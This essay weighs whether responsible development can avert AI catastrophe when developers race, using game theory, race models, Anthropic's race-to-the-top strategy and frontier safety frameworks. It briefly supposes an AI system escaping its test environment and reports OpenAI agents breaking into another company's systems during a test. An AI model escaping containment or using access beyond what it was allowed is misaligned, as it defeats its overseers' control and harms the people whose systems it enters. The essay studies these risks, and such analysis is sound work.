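# Can responsible development prevent technological catastrophe when developers compete?

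## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Responsible development means building a technology with care, accepting a duty to the public, and being willing to leave some things unbuilt. People have asked whether this can prevent a catastrophe since at least the first atomic bomb. The question gets much harder when several developers are pursuing the same invention and each expects to lose something if another gets there first, as is now the case with artificial intelligence.

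Suppose a company tests a new AI system and finds that it sometimes breaks out of the closed environment its engineers built for it. The engineers know they could reduce the danger with two more months of work on the safeguards, but they expect a competitor to release a similar system in that time and win over customers, investors and perhaps some of their colleagues. The company must decide whether to delay the release for this work or release the system on schedule without it.

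Something close to this happened in public in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping it. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations that same week, Martin still doubted that the companies would slow down. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to go first without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

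### From Ellul to responsible innovation

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, gave the bleakest answer. He used "technique" to mean tools and methods together with the relationships through which they develop and spread. In *The Technological System* (published in English in 1980), he argued that technique had become self-perpetuating and followed its own logic, whatever people intended or thought right. If he was right, a conscientious engineer can change who builds a technology, and perhaps when, but not whether it gets built. Martin finds a similar "collective fatalism" in today's AI industry, the belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. The claim is hard to test because technologies that nobody built leave little evidence.

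Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when he wrote the pessimistic essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because each might produce machines or organisms that copy themselves and keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information, at least for a time, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to create the newer dangers. Companies were doing most of the work on these technologies, rather than government laboratories.

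Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which meant that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, even if this means giving up certain kinds of knowledge. He saw that competition stood in the way. He thought an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such a race is very hard to end once begun. This time the race would be driven by "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know" rather than by a wartime enemy. Even the wartime case troubled him, because the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb out of fear that Hitler would get one, carried on after Germany's defeat. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum.

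Joy found hope in the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the Americans realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so the country would be safer without them. This precedent is rather unusual, because a developer who is better off not building something has no dilemma, whatever its rivals do. Joy expected commercial technologies to be much harder to give up, requiring verification "on an unprecedented scale" and scientists who would blow the whistle even if it harmed them.

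John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision because he saw the technology coming but overlooked the people who might get in its way. In the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but environmentalists, protesters, worried scientists, regulators, treaties against proliferation, and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl together slowed the industry "to a crawl". Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable a year before the reply, but by April 2000 consumers were boycotting them and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid thought Joy's warning might itself help to prevent what he feared, as they believed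 the warnings of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had done. In a longer reply a year later, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) granted that self-replication posed a profound challenge but thought that tunnel vision made the threats seem too large and the solutions too small.

Part of the first reply has aged badly, namely its claims that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense or command of language. Its historical argument holds up better, but people living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl became worried because the reactors there had failed. Society slowed the technology after accidents that it survived, and the disasters Joy had in mind might not allow a second attempt. Apart from some of the scientists, the pressure to slow down also came from outside the firms that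 were building the technology, so the example gives more support to public control than to relying on developers' consciences.

The idea that society shapes technology nonetheless prevails among scholars. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society) calls it the reigning paradigm, but observes that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, talks as though the technology were fundamentally out of control.

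If society can shape a technology, somebody has to work out how to do so well. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) proposes four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through possible consequences, including unwanted ones. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion brings in people outside the project, and responsiveness is the capacity to change course in light of the other three. The framework came partly from a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. That origin is both a strength and a limitation. A public funder can make its money conditional on good answers to the questions the framework raises, but a research project that stops to think does not usually lose its customers to a competitor, as an AI company might.

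### What care consists of, and three claims about it

For a company in a race, responsible development means three kinds of conduct. The first and most familiar is careful design and testing. It carries a "safety tax", the extra time, money or lost performance compared with building without that care. The second is stating a duty to the public in a charter or published policy, so that outsiders can hold the company to it. The third is restraint, which means making a sacrifice by not building, delaying or limiting a technology that the company could build. Dropping a product nobody wanted doesn't count as restraint, because the company sacrifices nothing.

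Competitive pressure is the loss of money, staff, influence or security that a developer expects if rivals get ahead. It affects restraint more than testing or statements of public duty. Testing may partly pay for itself because customers dislike faulty products, and a statement of public duty can put a developer at little disadvantage until someone tries to enforce it. Most of the dispute is about restraint because nothing similar offsets the pressure against it.

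People who say that responsible development can prevent catastrophe may mean any of three things:

- One careful developer can avert the catastrophe, even if its rivals are careless.
- All the developers can avert it by choosing care voluntarily.
- All the developers can avert it if binding rules require care of everyone.

Suppose, as a toy example, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to about 7.8%. If all five cut their risk to 0.2%, it falls to about 1%. To get the chance below 7.8%, a single careful developer would have to reduce the risk from the others, for example by persuading them to copy it or by using its own technology to protect against theirs.

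Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others. For example, a lone company's pause could be futile even if a rule that made every company pause would work. A company could also prove its own good conduct without showing that its rivals will follow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes voluntary from binding measures. He calls voluntary action by companies "a no-brainer" and believes that government action will also be necessary to some extent. He is warier of government action because rules can destroy economic value or coerce people whose scepticism may turn out to be right, and they often backfire. All three claims also rest on a separate assumption, that care works when developers practise it.

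### Why a developer might race against its own judgement

An external cost is harm that someone's action causes to people who have no say in it and aren't compensated. Suppose a company worth $100 billion believes that its next release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and a $300 million programme of tests would remove that chance. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the tests are worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it counts only its own losses, it will skip the tests even if it has no competitors.

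Making companies pay for all the harm they cause does not fully solve this. Joy cites David Forrest's argument that nanotechnology developers could never pay for destroying the biosphere under strict liability, which makes a developer owe compensation even if it was not at fault. In theory, nobody should therefore undertake the work, but if a developer did so and destroyed the biosphere, nobody could collect the compensation.

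Rivalry adds another problem, which two simple games illustrate. In each game, two developers, A and B, simultaneously choose to be careful or to race. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, in units of whatever they care about. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

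If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing gives A one point more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do, and B can reason in the same way. Both race and get 2 each, though both would have got 3 if they had been careful. The outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The situation is also a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

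The second game, the stag hunt, is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by being careful if B is careful (4 against 3), and better by racing only if B races (2 against 1). There are two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both racing, and the developers can get stuck in the worse one because they mistrust each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for care and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B.

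Martin describes AI companies as reluctant to slow down without assurance about the other side, which fits the stag hunt better than the "kind of prisoner's dilemma" he says the companies see. The difference matters because in a stag hunt a believable promise of restraint may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance is useless because a developer certain of its rival's restraint still gains most by racing, so something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 points for racing would be enough in the first table. Care would then score 3 against 2 for racing if the rival is careful, and 1 against 0 if the rival races.

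Which game the developers are in depends largely on what a developer expects to gain by racing alone. The first table fits better if it expects a lasting lead and little danger to itself, and the second if it expects to suffer along with everyone else when things go wrong. Both tables leave out degrees of care, repeated encounters and third competitors, though formal models of technology races include some of these. The tables also count only what the developers get. When racing harms other people, two racing developers may be content with their 2 points each while the public does very badly.

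### Who is competing in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their best public models appear from outside to be less than a month apart. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from all three between 9 and 18 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are tied at about 174 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, with annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and roughly $70 billion for OpenAI. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's newest model overtook Google's that month with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Public models are an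 imperfect guide, because OpenAI has an unreleased model that is already ahead of anything it sells, and the lead between unreleased models could be longer. Parekh and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, both describe a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Pejic, writing after Anthropic's stock-market debut, places OpenAI in a "down-round trap", meaning that it may have to raise money at a lower valuation than before. Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as Alibaba are also competing, but how many months they trail is much less certain. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

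There are five competing views of what responsible development can achieve in a field like this. The first is that developers can make the danger small through their own choices, and that one company's good practice can lead its rivals to follow, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. The second is that there will be a race to the bottom, in which each developer takes less care because the others do, or might. The third is that rivals will hold back voluntarily once each believes it would share in the disaster. The fourth is that the law should require care, with checks good enough for each developer to know that the others are complying. The fifth is that holding back does more harm than good, because it delays cures and wealth or hands the lead to someone less scrupulous.

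## The view that builders' choices can make the danger small

Amodei is the best-known defender of the idea that developers can keep the danger small through their own choices, an idea that led him to help found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a "middle way" between leaving AI unbuilt, which would give up its benefits or hand it to authoritarian states, and recklessly building it too fast. Anthropic would show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety.

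Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that what developers do changes the odds of disaster. When he was deciding whether to work on AI, some people imagined that building it was like rolling dice, with some fixed chance of disaster. He calls this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". Whether someone can use a system to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built systems may also be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. Amodei accepts that the risks will never reach zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

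The phrase "very small" seems slightly at odds with another of Amodei's estimates. According to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026), a Polish profile, he has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%. The two claims are compatible if the higher estimate reflects how he expects people to behave and "very small" describes the risk if they behaved well. Most of the danger would then come from bad choices, which is what he believes.

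This is also the part of his view that Amodei argues for least. In January he had called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who think nothing will help do not try. But care can reduce a risk and still leave it large, as it does for climbers on the most dangerous mountains. His evidence is mostly about the near future. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and expects that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) highlights a less encouraging passage from the September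 essay, in which he concedes that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### How one company's care could spread

Even if Amodei is right about all of that, he still needs a way for one company's care to spread to the others. His proposal is a race to the top, in which a company sets an example and "market-like forces" then push rivals towards it in several ways. He explicitly distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

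One is publication, because a rival can adopt a published safety method for less than it would cost to invent one, which lowers its safety tax. Anthropic, for instance, built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own safety policy, reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

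Hiring is the route Amodei describes in most detail. Many recruits tell him they joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. This is plausible where rivals are bidding for the same few researchers, but the evidence is his own recollection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the dynamic but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite X whether or not it affected their decision. The rival may therefore get a false idea of how much X helps with recruiting.

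Amodei says customers and the press can "sometimes" have a similar effect. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its AI, and Amodei refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. Spider's Web reports that Americans uninstalled OpenAI's ChatGPT at three times the usual rate over the next day, and Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes supporters chalking messages of encouragement outside the company's headquarters. The public rewarded the refusal, but OpenAI announced the same evening that it had signed the contract Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon, which was also a customer, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A rival could have concluded either that such a refusal helps a company or that it hurts one.

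The last way a developer can reduce the danger is to publish detailed analyses of the risks it finds, which can help the public and its officials oversee the whole industry. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei cited the cybersecurity risks revealed by Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to argue that the transparency laws he had supported until then were not enough. This approach has worked less well for biology. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching some dangerous level of ability would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it admits that this mostly did not happen. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish.

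### Did rivals copy the safety frameworks?

The best-documented candidate for a race to the top is the frontier safety framework, a public document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards each would trigger. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and hoped it would be a prototype for other companies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic was first and say many of the others modelled their frameworks on its policy.

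However, governments were pushing in the same direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies agreed to produce such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Two Anthropics*, by the commentator Philipp Dubach, is a personal blog post, but it argues soundly that similar frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance just as well.

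The earliest imitators acted before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge cannot explain their decisions. They may, however, already have expected governments to ask for something. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, helped Anthropic develop its policy and published a general proposal for such policies later the same month. METR's work, rather than Anthropic's influence on the market, may therefore explain some of the spread.

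METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but, despite their pledge and the example of other developers, had published no framework by late 2025. They include France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu and MiniMax. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks from frontier developers, and both Anthropic and the GovAI researchers say the voluntary ones helped shape those rules. Most likely, imitation explains the first few frameworks and the form they all took, while governments explain much of the later spread.

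The frameworks that spread also varied in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's framework 49% on governance, OpenAI's 35%, Microsoft's 25% and Amazon's 21%. Because some companies had made the stronger commitments, the study suggests that low scores may reflect choices rather than limits on what a company can promise. It also warns that a company's internal practice may be better or worse than its published framework.

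A newer case looks more like plain imitation. In September 2026 Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his pledge as directly mirroring Amodei's. OpenAI also had its own reason to agree, because in July its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the idea too, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. Infobae notes that embedded evaluators let outsiders check what a developer is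 doing without slowing it down.

How widely a safety practice spreads seems to depend on its cost. Anthropic says it could adopt its current safeguards alone, but stricter ones "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Partly for this reason, it revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new version does commit Anthropic to trying to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome that clause as support for a race to the top, but worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

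### "Someone will build it anyway"

None of this explains why a company worried about AI should build it in the first place. Anthropic's answer is a claim about what would happen otherwise. It calls its position "a calculated bet", in a passage that Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes: if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The bet pays off only if several things are true:

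- Others would build powerful AI about as soon if the careful company stayed out.
- The careful company is safer than whoever would have taken its place, and remains so.
- Being at the frontier lets it make the others safer, or protect people from them.
- Its presence does not make the others more dangerous by a larger amount.

Amodei's evidence for the first of these is that the developers are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which he says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one company's departure would delay AI very little. But that doesn't mean AI is coming whatever anyone does. Each company can cite the others as proof that its own restraint would be futile, and by continuing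 to build for that reason, it helps bring about the outcome it predicts. Followers may also be close behind partly because the leaders keep showing them what works. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

Giving the developers in the earlier toy example unequal risks shows how much depends on the other premises. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, careless one has a 10% chance, with the chances again independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 13.5%. The table shows how this chance changes when different developers reduce their own risk.

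| Each of the four | The fifth | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 1% | 5% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the four careful developers become ten times safer, the total risk falls by about three percentage points. Halving the risk from the careless one lowers it more. So the leaders' care matters mainly if it spreads to the careless developer. The record of the frameworks is not very encouraging on this point, since most of the companies that published nothing were not leaders.

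The same numbers can be used to test the bet. If one of the four had never existed, the total risk would be 12.7% rather than 13.5%, so by taking part it adds a little under one percentage point. It can offset that with a small reduction in the fifth developer's risk, from 10% to about 9.1%. The case for taking part is stronger if a less careful developer would otherwise have taken its place. If that developer's risk were 5%, the total would be 17%, so the careful company would reduce the danger just by being there instead. These calculations assume that its presence doesn't change the other developers' risk or speed.

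### Whether a careful leader speeds up the field

Critics have made this objection to Anthropic for years. Several of its founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, and Anthropic now sells some of the most capable systems in the world. Each strong release gives rivals a new standard to beat and investors a reason to fund the attempt.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this "a real tension" and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly and made many mistakes. He replies that a leader does more to raise other companies' standards, and that Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

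Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, challenged that record in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange. Calvin's list included an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded with a list of things that had hurt the company commercially, including strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model, the quarrel with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He said the business items on Calvin's list were ordinary and predated his own call for pacing, and he agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, including the remark about second place.

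Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says. It doesn't settle Calvin's question, because a company can make real sacrifices and still bring dangerous systems closer. Amodei's own case for pacing makes this harm hard to dismiss, since he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose, in the example above, that another year of safety research would cut every developer's risk by a tenth, and that the field loses that year because the careful company is present. To keep the total risk from rising, the company would then have to bring the careless developer's risk down from 10% to about 7.8%, instead of 9.1%. If the year would cut risk by more than a tenth, the careless developer's risk would have to fall further.

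Amodei says in a footnote to the November essay that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to push for first place, since it could get most of the benefit with less acceleration if it could influence its rivals nearly as well from second place. Anthropic has recently moved a little in that direction by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

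Mowshowitz's deeper complaint is that the practices rivals would copy are not good enough. On his reading, Amodei has to believe that "operational excellence", together with moderate caution, can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that sloppy work makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he expects more capable systems to pose problems of another kind, and he considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate". On this view, Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one towards good practice, and drawing its rivals into both. The second race does not justify the first if the good practice would be inadequate even after everyone had adopted it.

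The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is especially dismissive of a new commitment by Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

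Whether these critics are right depends on how dangerous a well-run developer still is, which the example assumed to be 1% a year or less. Suppose instead that the best current practice leaves a risk of 3% a year, and that the four careful developers had underestimated their own risk. The total risk would start at 20.3% a year. If the race to the top then succeeded completely and the fifth developer became as careful as the rest, the total would fall to 14.1%, a real improvement but still about a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe every year.

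## The view that competition wears caution away

A race to the top depends on good practice spreading from one developer to the others. Pessimists expect carelessness to spread more easily, because a developer that drops a precaution gains speed at once and its rivals then have to respond. They therefore predict a race to the bottom. As in the prisoner's dilemma, this can happen even if every developer would prefer a safer race.

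Many specialists share the worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, and "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if current practices continue, and a 5% to 10% chance if people adopt pragmatic safeguards. These figures are opinions, but the theory behind the worry is precise enough to check.

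### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016, presents the best-known model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI and ends the race. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels affect the risk of disaster only through the competitive pressure they put on the winner.

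A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company on good terms with its rivals could still have a high *e* if it expects to lose all its customers to the winner.

The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the leading team is usually far enough ahead that cutting precautions seldom changes who wins. The teams are almost equally capable when µ is close to zero, so the most reckless one wins and every team ends up taking no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting precautions speeds up development only slightly.

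### How much safety a lead can buy

The model is easiest to follow with two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader's advantage in capability is *D*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than *D* below the leader's.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*, so defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower on average. If the follower instead cuts its safety to just under *s* − *D*, it wins and gets almost *s* − *D*. It will accept defeat as long as

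*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain safety of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule and apply it to any number of teams by defining *D* as the gap between the best two.

Even the leading team cannot be as careful as it would like, because the follower could then win by cutting its own safety. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader in the second case chose safety of 0.8, the follower would get an expected payoff of 0.4 by accepting defeat but almost 0.5 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 and winning. The chance of disaster would then be just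 over 50%.

### Why more teams and more information can add danger

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research at the time was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, one team may consider lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

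If a team lowers its safety level *s* by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The extra risk of disaster matters only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* equal teams, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and every team chooses that safety level, up to a maximum of 1.

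This is why having more competitors is more dangerous. A team among five expects to lose four fifths of the time, and when it loses, its own carelessness would make no difference to it. But carelessness speeds it up just as much as it would against a single rival.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses safety of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so stronger teams take fewer risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the *D*/*e* rule applies. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2.

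| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

More teams, more enmity between them and more information about their capabilities all increase the danger here. Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. When everyone's capabilities are public, even a highly capable team cuts its precautions if another such team is close behind.

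More information or more competitors sometimes make disaster less likely. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ of only 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

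The result about information is awkward for people who want AI companies to be more open, but it concerns only information about how capable each team is. A public ranking of AI systems by ability is close to the kind of information that raises the risk in the paper's model, but a published safety test is not. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can destroy the trust that teams would need to reach an agreement.

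### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about crowding. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources, such as money and computing power, between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows it down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

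The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms keep racing even though achieving it has a negative expected value. For example, suppose a firm values being first with a safe AGI at 1 and a catastrophe at −10, and believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds it. Being first is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −2, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −1.6. In its account of the work, UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors teach, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

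This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. But the firm in the example assumes that the risk stays at 20% whether or not it joins, even though, by the paper's own result, dividing an industry among more firms raises the risk. If joining pushed the chance of catastrophe above about 24%, the firm would do better to stay out, and the argument that it may as well race because others are racing would fail.

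Competition could also raise the risk by leaving less time for safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits the computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The risk falls this much because safety research continues during the extra time, and each year of it removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage.

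Gan also tests a case in which the race continues but every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%. If that is even roughly right, a race to the top in computing power for safety that didn't change the labs' speed would leave most of the danger in place.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the target to which he fitted the value of safety research all come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then set the strength of competition in the model to produce that behaviour. The model is therefore useful for working out what follows if labs race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

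### Careless firms that simply outgrow the others

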